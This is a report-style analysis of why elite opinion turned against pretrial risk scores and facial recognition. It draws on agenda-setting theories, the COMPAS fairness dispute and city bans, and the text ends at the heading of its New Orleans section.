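# Sudden reversals in elite opinion on algorithmic decision-making: causes, duration and lessons for frontier AI policy

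## What counts as a sudden reversal of elite opinion?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed score, match, ranking or prediction to make or guide a decision that affects people. For example, pretrial risk software uses facts such as a defendant's age and record of missed court dates to compute a score that estimates the chance of a new arrest or another missed hearing, and a judge considers that score when deciding on release. Police facial recognition software looks for a match. An officer submits a photograph from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces in a database, one of which may belong to the person in the picture. A social media feed ranks posts based on how likely the user is to click, watch or reply.

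Opinion about algorithmic decision-making has turned quickly several times. People who had praised a system condemned it within a few years, and some of them gradually returned to their earlier view. To judge whether these episodes help predict how governments will treat frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), we first need to define a reversal and explain how to recognise one.

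Elite opinion means the publicly stated views of legislators, officials, journalists, advocacy leaders, recognised experts and company executives. These people write the rules or make statements that reach those who do, and calling them "elite" implies nothing about their merit. The definition excludes their private beliefs and polls of the general public. A reversal is a change in the prevailing elite position from favourable to hostile, or the other way, over a period of weeks to a few years. A fall in support from 55% to 45% is therefore a reversal, but a larger fall from 90% to 60% is not, because most still support it.

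### Attention, framing, position and law

People who talk about a "backlash" often conflate four things, each of which can change without the others. Salience is how much attention an issue receives, whatever position people take on it. Framing is which aspect of the issue people stress, such as efficiency, bias, safety or competition with China. Stated position is whether a person speaks for or against, and enacted policy is what the law or an agency's rules require.

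Nuclear power is the standard example of a change in framing. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) write in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as sure that it was dangerous. Opinion on pesticides changed in a similar way. In 1957 the US government began spraying almost the whole South from the air to wipe out the fire ant; twenty years later, the public linked pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. People could have discussed both cheap power and radiation risk throughout. Baumgartner and Jones argue that every policy has several competing images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time. An official who has always thought risk scores both efficient and biased can therefore sound like a supporter one year and a critic the next, depending on which half of that view reporters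 ask about.

Attention to an issue can also grow without changing the law, even after a year of angry hearings. Major change requires a place on the agenda of Congress or the president, according to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, but opponents often weaken reforms when decisions are made.

### Changed minds, new voices and new office-holders

Suppose that 100 people have taken a public position on a risk score, 60 for it and 40 against. If 50 new critics join the debate, supporters make up 60 of 150 people, or 40%, and the prevailing view has gone from favourable to hostile although nobody has changed their mind. In general, with *s* supporters, *c* critics and *n* new critics, the favourable share is *s*/(*s* + *c* + *n*). Critics outnumber supporters once *n* exceeds *s* − *c*, which in this example takes 21 new critics.

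Support could also reach the same 40% in two other ways. Twenty of the original supporters might change their minds (conversion), or twenty supporters might lose their seats or jobs to twenty critics, without anyone changing their mind (replacement). An observer who sees only the two percentages cannot tell whether conversion, entry or replacement occurred.

The difference affects how easily opinion can shift back. If the 50 newcomers lose interest and leave, support returns to 60% without anyone having been persuaded. Converts have given public reasons for their new view and would have to explain themselves again if they went back. Replaced officials stay out at least until the next election or appointment, so replacement matters more where opinion has divided along party lines.

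The entry of new people into a debate is probably more common than it looks. Baumgartner, Jones and their co-authors observe that when an issue spreads beyond the specialists who normally handle it, the newcomers typically want to change existing policy and often overwhelm the people previously in control. Their review also describes an exception in Virginie Guiraudon's work on immigration policy in Europe, where widening a dispute did not reliably help the losing side and could make its defeat worse.

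A researcher can separate the three by following named people. This means listing everyone who took a position in each of two years, such as 2016 and 2020, and computing the favourable share for each year among those who appear on both lists. If that share stayed at 60% while the overall figure fell to 40%, the cause was a change in who was speaking. The researcher can then check who holds which office to see how much of that change was replacement. Real episodes will usually combine the three.

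### Why change comes suddenly

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the most widely used account in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He built on Cohen, March and Olsen's 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon sorted the activity around government into three streams. In the problem stream, people come to think a condition needs public action because a statistic worsens, an event shocks them or an existing programme visibly fails. In the policy stream, less visible specialists work up proposals. According to Schiff's *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), these proposals have to be technically feasible, financially feasible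 and compatible with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest group activity and who holds office.

Major change becomes likely when the three streams meet. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. He used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who invest time and resources in joining a favoured solution to a current problem. Attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a response from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016), so the solution has to exist before there is demand for it, and most windows close unused. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Kingdon's book, a window can close because participants feel they have dealt with the matter, because they fail to get action, or because the event that opened it passes.

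On this account, adoption is quick, preparation is slow and the opening is brief. Kingdon's framework doesn't specify how brief, so a window of three weeks and one of three years would both fit it. Kingdon's book has more than 30,000 citations, but critics have long complained about this looseness. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics have found that studies using the framework lack rigour and use the same terms but define them differently.

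Kingdon had written that problems need "a little push" from a crisis, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, wanted a category of events he could count, so in 1997 he defined a potential focusing event as sudden, relatively rare, harmful, concentrated in a particular place or community, and known to the public and policymakers almost simultaneously. Birkland (2018) still held that Kingdon's original notion was too broad. A fatal self-driving car crash fits Birkland's definition, but an audit showing that a risk score errs more often for one group of defendants does not, because it doesn't report something that happened on a particular day. In Kingdon's terms, the audit is an indicator.

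The definition includes the word "potential" because many sudden harms pass without consequence, so a researcher has to show that attention rose afterwards. Any rise should come within days, because the public hears about the harm before the company or the agency has time to prepare its account. Birkland notes that an event also gives advocates material for more effective arguments. The definition does not specify how long the effect lasts, which depends on how advocates use that material.

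Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied eight American policy issues across the twentieth century and found long periods of near stability interrupted by bursts of large change, a pattern they named punctuated equilibrium. Most issues are handled by a small community of specialists. When a single interest dominates that community and a simple, positive image protects it, Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. Pressure for change meets resistance and dies down, a process known as negative feedback. Congress and the president leave the monopoly alone because they can attend to only a few issues at once.

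Then the image changes from a question of engineering to one of danger. People who had no standing on the engineering feel entitled to speak, and courts, states and other committees offer them places to act. Each move encourages the next, a process called positive feedback. In one form of it, a cascade, each person who takes a public position makes it easier for another to do so. The trigger may be a great shock or an accumulation of small ones. Baumgartner and his co-authors compare the process to a sandpile, where grains falling at a steady rate cause landslides of very different sizes.

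Their example is American crime policy. Federal involvement was modest until the late 1960s. Then, as disorder spread through many cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans naming it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it began to move together. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures of attention stopped moving together and specialists regained control of the issue, so spending grew while the conditions that had produced it were fading.

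Every study of public budgets that the 2006 review covers found that yearly changes in spending have a tall peak near zero and fat tails (a leptokurtic distribution): there are many tiny changes, and more enormous ones than in a bell curve. The changes would follow a bell curve if governments adjusted smoothly to the many signals they receive. Hearings, newspaper coverage and newly introduced bills show this pattern less strongly than laws and budgets do. Baumgartner and his co-authors attribute this difference to friction. Rules such as supermajority requirements hold back action until pressure is strong enough to overcome them, and policy then jumps further than opinion did.

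On duration, this theory offers reformers the most hope. The newcomers create institutions that remain after the newcomers leave, so a short burst can shape outcomes for decades. Its proponents also claim the least ability to forecast, saying outright that they cannot predict when a punctuation will happen or how it will turn out.

Anthony Downs, an economist, had started from the public's limited patience. In his issue-attention cycle, as Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, laid it out, a problem passes through five stages:

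1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events, together with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem arises partly from arrangements that benefit many of them.
4. Interest declines as some grow discouraged, others feel threatened and the rest become bored.
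5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a kind of limbo, with occasional revivals.

Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, only that attention rarely stays sharply focused for very long. In his account, problems that go through the cycle tend to hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement. Pretrial scores fit the first condition well because they affect only people under arrest. Most adults, however, scroll through a ranked feed every day, so by Downs's reasoning interest in feeds should be harder to exhaust.

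Downs also thought that programmes and agencies created during the period of high attention almost always persist after the public loses interest, and that problems that have been through the cycle receive more attention on average than those still waiting for discovery. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this by coding 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transportation, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. Organisational activity peaked either with public concern or in the period just after it. The results support Downs on persistence, but decades are a coarse unit for studying reversals that take months.

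### Where the theories part company

The theorists disagree first about whether a sudden change needs a sudden cause. Birkland defines his events as sudden. Baumgartner and Jones also allow for a slow build-up, and Kingdon says a new administration can open a window without a disaster, on a date known in advance. Downs mentions dramatic events but adds "or for other reasons". Peter John, whose work on British urban spending the 2006 review cites, found that the interaction of media coverage and events explained major budget changes better than changes of party control did, though this evidence comes from a single policy area in one country.

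A second disagreement is about what happens when attention falls. Downs's account implies some lasting effects but a problem "still largely unresolved". Baumgartner and Jones's account suggests a new equilibrium, perhaps with the old monopoly gone for good. The 66% figure fits both, since activity can stay high while the underlying problem stays bad. Choosing between them would require evidence of what the surviving agencies achieved, which a count of agencies doesn't provide.

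None of the four theories is really about the positions people state. Downs explains salience, Birkland explains jumps in salience, Kingdon explains how proposals reach the agenda, and Baumgartner and Jones connect framing to policy. Downs can explain why people stop discussing facial recognition when interest declines, but not why a legislator who voted for a ban would vote to repeal it. A full swing from praise to condemnation and back needs a further explanation, and the distinction between conversion, entry and replacement is a good place to look for one.

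### How to measure a reversal, and how each measure misleads

The most common method is to code news coverage. Researchers mark each article in an index or sample for subject and tone, then count the articles for each year and the balance of favourable to hostile ones. Baumgartner and Jones used *The New York Times* and the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazines, and compared the results with "reality checks", their term for data on whether the underlying problem had grown. News coverage exaggerates agreement. If it focuses on one image of an issue at a time, the articles will look unanimous even when the people quoted in them disagree. During a media storm, when many outlets pursue one story at once, a hundred hostile articles may rest on the judgement of half a dozen people.

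Congressional hearings provide a long and consistent record, but committee leaders choose the subjects and witnesses. A sudden run of critical hearings may mean that legislators have changed their minds, or only that the committee has a new chair. Hearings also cannot replace other measures of attention. In the crime case, hearings, headlines and public concern moved together for a few years and then diverged, and Baumgartner and his co-authors could not tell which was the primary cause.

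Position statements, such as open letters, testimony and press releases, come closest to measuring opinion directly, but people choose whether to make them. Suppose 33 of the 60 supporters in the earlier example go quiet while all 40 critics keep speaking. Supporters are then 27 of the 67 remaining voices, so measured support is again 40%, although nobody has changed their mind, joined the group or lost their job. Companies and officials have good reasons to stay silent in the weeks after a scandal, so counts of statements are least reliable when they seem to show the largest shifts.

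Votes are binding and public, but they make gradual change look abrupt. If a bill needs 60 votes in a chamber of 100, and support grows by two seats a year from a base of 50, the bill fails for four years and passes in the fifth, even though opinion moved at the same pace throughout. Legislators also vote on packages, so a member who wants a budget passed may accept a facial recognition clause inside it.

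Peters and Hogwood measured changes in government organisation, and they acknowledge that this measure has a similar flaw. The Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment without significant changes in structure, and governments also move offices between departments without changing what the offices do.

### Scandals and the federal AI agenda

Daniel Schiff's study gives reason for caution about reading the history of algorithmic systems as a string of scandals, each with its policy response. He analysed 63 strategic documents on AI, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and selected for its AI website. He coded them paragraph by paragraph and recorded, among other things, every focusing event. He classed protests, scandals and disasters as "transformative" events, and geopolitical and military developments, technical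 advances, adoption by industry and government, contests in games and warnings from experts as "traditional" ones.

Schiff found at least one traditional event in 40 of the documents and at least one protest, scandal or disaster in only 10. Nearly 96% of all the events in the documents were traditional. Federal officials were thus quite willing to cite events, but overwhelmingly those related to economic strength and international rivalry. Many other events took place in the period, and Schiff lists biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring algorithms and self-driving car crashes among those that very few of the documents discussed.

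Schiff nonetheless found an ethics frame in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the most frequent frame in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Much of the concern for ethics served other goals. Officials, for example, wanted public trust because it would speed adoption. The four most common proposals were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training, which together made up 53% of the solutions he coded. Policy had changed little despite the considerable change in framing. Drawing on Kingdon's policy stream, Schiff tentatively suggests that privacy and bias at least seemed open to technical fixes, while proposals to reduce inequality or regulate AI strictly went beyond what American policymakers would accept.

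Schiff acknowledges most of the study's limits. He did all the coding alone. His definition of an event is looser than Birkland's, and the documents come mainly from executive agencies, so scandals may have influenced legislators or the public without appearing in them. Strategy papers are also a poor source for causes, because an agency that dropped a facial recognition contract after a wrongful arrest would have little reason to mention the arrest in a plan for American leadership in AI.

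Scandals sometimes change policy. Parties normally controlled policymaking in Belgium, but in the 1990s the Dutroux affair, a major police failure, disrupted that system because it confronted politicians with emotive information they could not ignore. Baumgartner and his co-authors cite two separate studies to that effect.

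## Why did bail reformers turn against risk scores?

Opinion turned against pretrial risk scores without a sudden disaster like the Dutroux affair. Journalists published damaging error rates in 2016, but five organisations of American defence lawyers endorsed the tools in 2017. A leading bail reform group stopped supporting them only in 2020, and many courts never stopped using them. Reformers' reasons for turning against the scores depend on what the tools compute and what reformers wanted them to replace.

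### From an arrest record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013, is one of the most studied pretrial tools. It separately estimates how likely a defendant is, after release, to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for violence. The weights are public. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the score for missed court dates gives one point for a charge already pending at the time of the offence and one for any earlier conviction. One missed court date in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older one adds one. A defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one missed date last year has four of the possible seven points, which the tool converts to a scale from 1 to 6.

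The score for new arrests uses seven factors, including age, past convictions and past sentences to incarceration, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*. The violence score is a flag that is either present or absent. None of the three scores uses race. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a second formula that some courts then apply. It combines the scores with local factors, such as the jurisdiction's resources and tolerance for risk, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. The same record can therefore lead to different recommendations in neighbouring counties.

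Under cash bail, defendants who cannot pay stay in jail even if they pose little danger. Reformers hoped that risk scores would show judges how many defendants return to court without trouble, and persuade them to release more people without requiring money. Five defender organisations made this case on 10 May 2017 in the National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They pointed to Washington, DC, where 90% of arrestees were released before trial without a financial bond, and to New Jersey, which had just introduced a statewide tool and reported the same rate. In Kentucky, Black and white defendants at the same risk level on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) missed court or were rearrested at almost identical rates, which the signatories took as evidence that the tool did not discriminate.

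Legislators had other motives. In *The liberal dream of smart detention?*, Wenzelburger and König examined all 50 states over two decades and found that pressures such as a large prison population or heavy public debt made a state more likely to use a pretrial tool statewide. The slogan of the time, "smart on crime", let politicians reduce jail numbers without looking lenient. Support for the tools therefore rested on arguments about both efficiency and equality, and only the equality argument was open to attack on grounds of race.

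### ProPublica's error rates and the developer's reply

In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, attacked a different tool, COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now equivant) that scores defendants from 1 to 10. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them to later criminal records and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their main comparison covers 7,214 people with at least two years of follow-up.

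| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among people with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher-risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were labeled lower-risk far more often than Black ones.

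equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Its defence relied on the last row, where roughly six in ten flagged people of either race were later arrested again, so a flag meant about the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica answered that a tool that looks even-handed to a judge looks very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

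Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend (in practice, who have a new arrest).
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool did not flag.
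- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool did flag.

A tool can treat two groups the same way and still have a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Because 60% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in total, 200 of them mistakenly. The false positive rate is therefore 40%, or 200 of the 500 people who did not reoffend. In the second group the base rate is 40%. The tool flags 240 of the 400 reoffenders and 400 people in total, so it mistakenly flags 160 of the 600 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 26.7%.

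A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 26.7% while keeping the PPV at 60%, but the tool would then miss 60% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool with the same PPV for both cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both. Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance remained at a much higher one.

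ProPublica's data contained an error that inflated the two-year reoffending rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but the correction made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its story.

Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, and the identity is no basis for preferring one row of the table to another. It also takes the recidivism rate, *p*, as given. Robinson and Koepke (2019), in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, explain why civil rights groups would not accept that rate. Police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, so some of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect policing. If so, even a perfectly calibrated tool predicts a biased outcome. This objection applies to every tool that learns from arrest records,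 including the PSA, and changing the threshold does not resolve it.

### Who changed position, and when

The defenders who signed the 2017 statement knew of the concern about racial bias. They wrote that the concern should guide how courts use the tools but not deter their use, and they called for validated tools "in all jurisdictions, as a necessary component of a fair pretrial release system".

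In 2018 a much larger group took the opposite view. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* had 119 signatories, including the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and more than a dozen local bail funds. They wanted to end secured money bail and release most defendants without scoring them. Where a tool stayed in use, they asked that it never recommend detention and that defence lawyers be able to inspect and challenge its inputs.

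The five defender organisations narrowed their support for risk scores in March 2019. Their revised *Joint Statement* (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA, 2019) supports a tool only where local defenders and affected communities expect it to reduce detention and help eliminate bias. It omits the earlier version's success stories from Washington and New Jersey, and a footnote acknowledges the "many thoughtful concerns" of the intervening two years.

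That July, 27 researchers from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton signed a statement arguing that no available tool could adequately tell one person's risk of violence from another's (summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns*, 2019). They sent it to policymakers in California and Missouri and recommended other reforms instead, according to The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*. In January 2020, after lobbying by the state's ACLU, the Ohio Supreme Court voted 5–2 to remove a requirement for such tools from its proposed criminal justice reforms.

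On 7 February 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute came out against risk tools, after years of urging counties to adopt them and end money bonds. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) said that the Institute had made a mistake, that it had not fully appreciated the objections it heard from civil rights groups about three years earlier, and that it had drawn up its plans without people who had experience of the system. The Institute had always opposed using scores to decide on detention, and it now also opposed using them to set conditions such as curfews and electronic monitoring.

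Meghan Guevara, an executive partner at the Institute, told The Appeal that the change "has been in process for the past two years", though it looked abrupt to outsiders. The racial justice protests of 2020 cannot have caused it, because it came more than three months before them.

Six days later the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (2020) announced new national standards that recommend risk tools. The association represents the agencies that supervise defendants before trial. It opposed money bail as firmly as the Institute did, and it argued that scores help expose bias in local bail decisions. The American Bar Association and the Conference of Chief Justices also continued to endorse pretrial assessment, according to a reply to critics that Law360 published.

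The Institute and the five defender organisations clearly changed position, since they signed both the earlier and the later statements. Many of the local groups that signed the 2018 statement look more like new entrants. The prevailing view therefore reversed among reform advocates, while the officials who run the tools, chief justices and pretrial agencies, mostly continued to support them.

The American Constitution Society (2018) counted dozens of jurisdictions and at least six whole states with pretrial tools when California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. In November 2020, California voters rejected that law in a referendum, Proposition 25. Opponents of the tools by then included the bail industry, whose business the law would have ended. A few weeks before the vote, Jeffrey Clayton, executive director of the American Bail Coalition, adopted the civil rights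 argument in *Pretrial Risk Assessment Is Biased And Indefensible* (Clayton, 2020), maintaining that the algorithms harm defendants. The vote left cash bail in place, which the Institute, NAPSA and the civil rights groups had all wanted to avoid. Because voters could only accept or reject the whole law, the result does not show how many opposed risk scores and how many supported cash bail.

### The Institute against the researchers

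The Pretrial Justice Institute gave its full reasons the same month in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020). It objected to weak prediction as well as biased data. The PSA's model for missed court dates has an accuracy of 0.644 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Roughly, if one defendant misses court and another does not, the tool ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time. More than nine in ten people with the PSA's violence flag are not arrested for violence while on release. In the Kentucky data, about 74% of people even in the PSA's highest risk group avoid a new arrest.

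James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan drafted an open letter in reply, and 18 other scholars endorsed it. The Utah Judicial Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2021) reproduces it next to the Institute's report, because a committee of judges and lawyers was reviewing the state's own use of the PSA. In a later journal article, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) argue that risk tools should be compared with a judge who has a few minutes and a stack of papers. That judge sees the same arrest history, with the same bias in it, and weighs it in ways nobody can inspect. They add that the evidence of racial bias in the tools comes largely from one tool in one county, and that some studies of other tools find better prediction for people of colour than for white people.

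The two sides were largely describing the same facts about violence. Desmarais and colleagues report that tools predict violent arrests much better than chance, and that typically fewer than 1% to 3% of released people are arrested for a violent offense. If the usual risk is 2% and a flag marks people with four times that risk, the flag is informative, but 92 of every 100 people flagged would not be arrested for violence. Accuracy statistics can't settle whether that justifies detaining someone, because that is a question about liberty.

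The researchers have the stronger argument about whether scores are worse than judges' unaided decisions. The Institute's report shows that scores are biased and imprecise, but to show that they make matters worse, the Institute would need evidence that judges do better without them. Its case against how scores are used in practice is stronger. In its 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a tool used it to decide whether to release or detain, a use the Institute had always opposed. The two camps wanted much the same system, with a presumption of release and detention hearings for a few. They disagreed mainly about whether scores would help bring it about or, as Robinson and Koepke report that many advocates feared, use up the energy for reform.

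### Did the tools reduce detention?

The success stories of 2017 are weak evidence for the tools, because places such as New Jersey changed their bail rules and introduced a tool at about the same time. In December 2019, Robinson and Koepke found no sign of harm to public safety, but concluded that it was still unclear whether the tools typically cause "substantial and lasting reductions in jailing". The Pretrial Justice Institute reported that, in its own campaign, some places released many more people and many did not, and that racial disparities persisted in both groups.

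Desmarais and colleagues are more positive about risk scores. They cite a systematic review and several newer studies in which decisions informed by scores led to less detention than decisions made without them. Where release rates did not rise, they blame judges who refused to release people regardless of their scores. In some of those places, judges would have released more people if they had followed the tool.

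Randomised trials can separate the effect of risk scores from that of other reforms made at the same time. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether the court saw the PSA in a given case. Their first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions. The later *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail, and that following the tool alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the humans made. Results from one county may not hold nationally, but these match neither the hope that scores would sharply reduce jail populations nor the fear that they would increase them.

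### Why states pulled back

*When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (König and Wenzelburger, 2021) examines three states that halted or heavily restricted pretrial tools. It finds that politicisation played the central role and that the tools' technical properties and performance mattered less. Once a tool became an issue in high-level politics, people publicly linked it to worries about secrecy, fairness and public safety, and politicians found it safer to keep the existing system.

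In their later article, Wenzelburger and König explain part of the political risk. If a defendant commits a violent crime after a tool has recommended release, opponents can blame the legislators who introduced it. A harmless person who sits in jail for a month rarely makes the news. They also found that states where Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature were more likely to use the tools. So by 2020, Republicans were wary of the tools, and civil rights groups that Democrats might have expected as allies opposed them.

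All three cases in the three-state study ended in a halt or restriction, so the study cannot show how often a tool survives a public dispute.

Wenzelburger and König list Iowa and Idaho as states that stopped a roll-out, and Alaska (2019) and Utah (2021) as states that repealed the use of existing tools. Tools did not always disappear after repeal. In October 2021 the Utah Judicial Council's committee on pretrial release was still reviewing the PSA annually, and a few months earlier a participant had been looking for money to update it.

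### How judges use the scores now

Pretrial tools are far more common today than when reformers first took them up. Twelve US jurisdictions had one at the turn of the century. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a 2022 count that found them statewide in eleven states and in 228 counties elsewhere. The Appeal estimated about 1,000 counties in early 2020, but that figure is not comparable with the 228, which excludes every county in the eleven states. At least six states had statewide tools in 2018, so the 2022 total suggests that adoption continued while advocates turned away, though different people did the counting.

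More recent evidence comes from individual jurisdictions. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested how well the PSA predicts missed court dates and new arrests there, and analysed the results separately by race and gender. *Triage Score* (2026) draws on another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where judges make the first decision on release and bail online, from a paper file and without a hearing. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies was still defending the tools in *Pretrial Assessments Bias and Disparities* (2024).

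Judges do not always follow the scores. In a 2019 national survey that Esthappan describes, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Researchers who watched judges at work found more resistance. Judges in one southern court saw the scores as a threat to their expertise and effectively ignored them. In Kentucky, use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators lost interest.

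Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023 and found that they used scores selectively, often to justify a harsher decision when they were short of time or worried about public criticism. This danger differs from the one in the COMPAS dispute, because even a perfectly fair score could increase detention if judges cite it mainly when it supports holding someone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), a study Esthappan cites, suggests that local news can also influence these decisions. Judges were more likely to override the scores with harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant on release was arrested for a violent crime.

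## Why were some facial recognition bans undone so soon?

Reform advocates took years to turn against pretrial scores, but lawmakers were much quicker both to ban facial recognition and to allow it again. New Orleans banned police use of it in December 2020 and allowed it again 19 months later. Virginia's ban on use by local police lasted a year. Other cities passed similar bans at about the same time and kept them.

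### Searching for one face and scanning a crowd

Face matching software turns a photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face, then measures how close that list is to others. A phone compares its user's face with one stored face, while a police search covers a whole database. NIST, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that errors have different consequences in the two cases. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, but a wrong match in a police search can lead police to investigate an innocent person.

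A search after a crime starts from one suspect, whereas live scanning checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list and alerts officers to matches at once. Suppose 50,000 people pass in a day and ten of them are on the list. If the software spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, officers get about 59 alerts, about 50 of them mistakes. Live scanning can also record where each person went.

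### What the accuracy tests found

The best-known evidence of bias comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested how accurately commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled their own set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

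Those programs are long out of date, and guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. NIST tested identification the following year, on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, reported that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. They expected smaller gaps from the most accurate algorithms, so a city's risk depended heavily on which product its police used.

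Facial recognition software that performs well in tests can still fail in police work. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, and street cameras often produce poor images. Officers can also ignore evidence that contradicts a match. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Hers is one of at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving the software in the United States as of March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The true number may be higher, because defendants do not always learn that police used it.

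### From San Francisco to the company pauses

In May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 to make it the first major American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed that summer. The movement was a year old when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, but the protests that followed gave it many more supporters. Boston passed a ban that June. Portland, Oregon, went further in September by also barring private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public.

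Three large companies acted within three weeks of Floyd's death. On 8 June IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its Rekognition software, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights.

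IBM's commitment proved the narrowest. In 2023 it took a contract to build a biometric system for the British Home Office that included face matching for police and immigration officers. Microsoft reaffirmed its position in 2024 by barring US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. In December 2025, federal law still did not specifically address police use of live facial recognition, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). The pauses probably had little effect on police, because specialist firms such as Clearview AI and NEC continued to sell to governments.

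### New Orleans bans the technology

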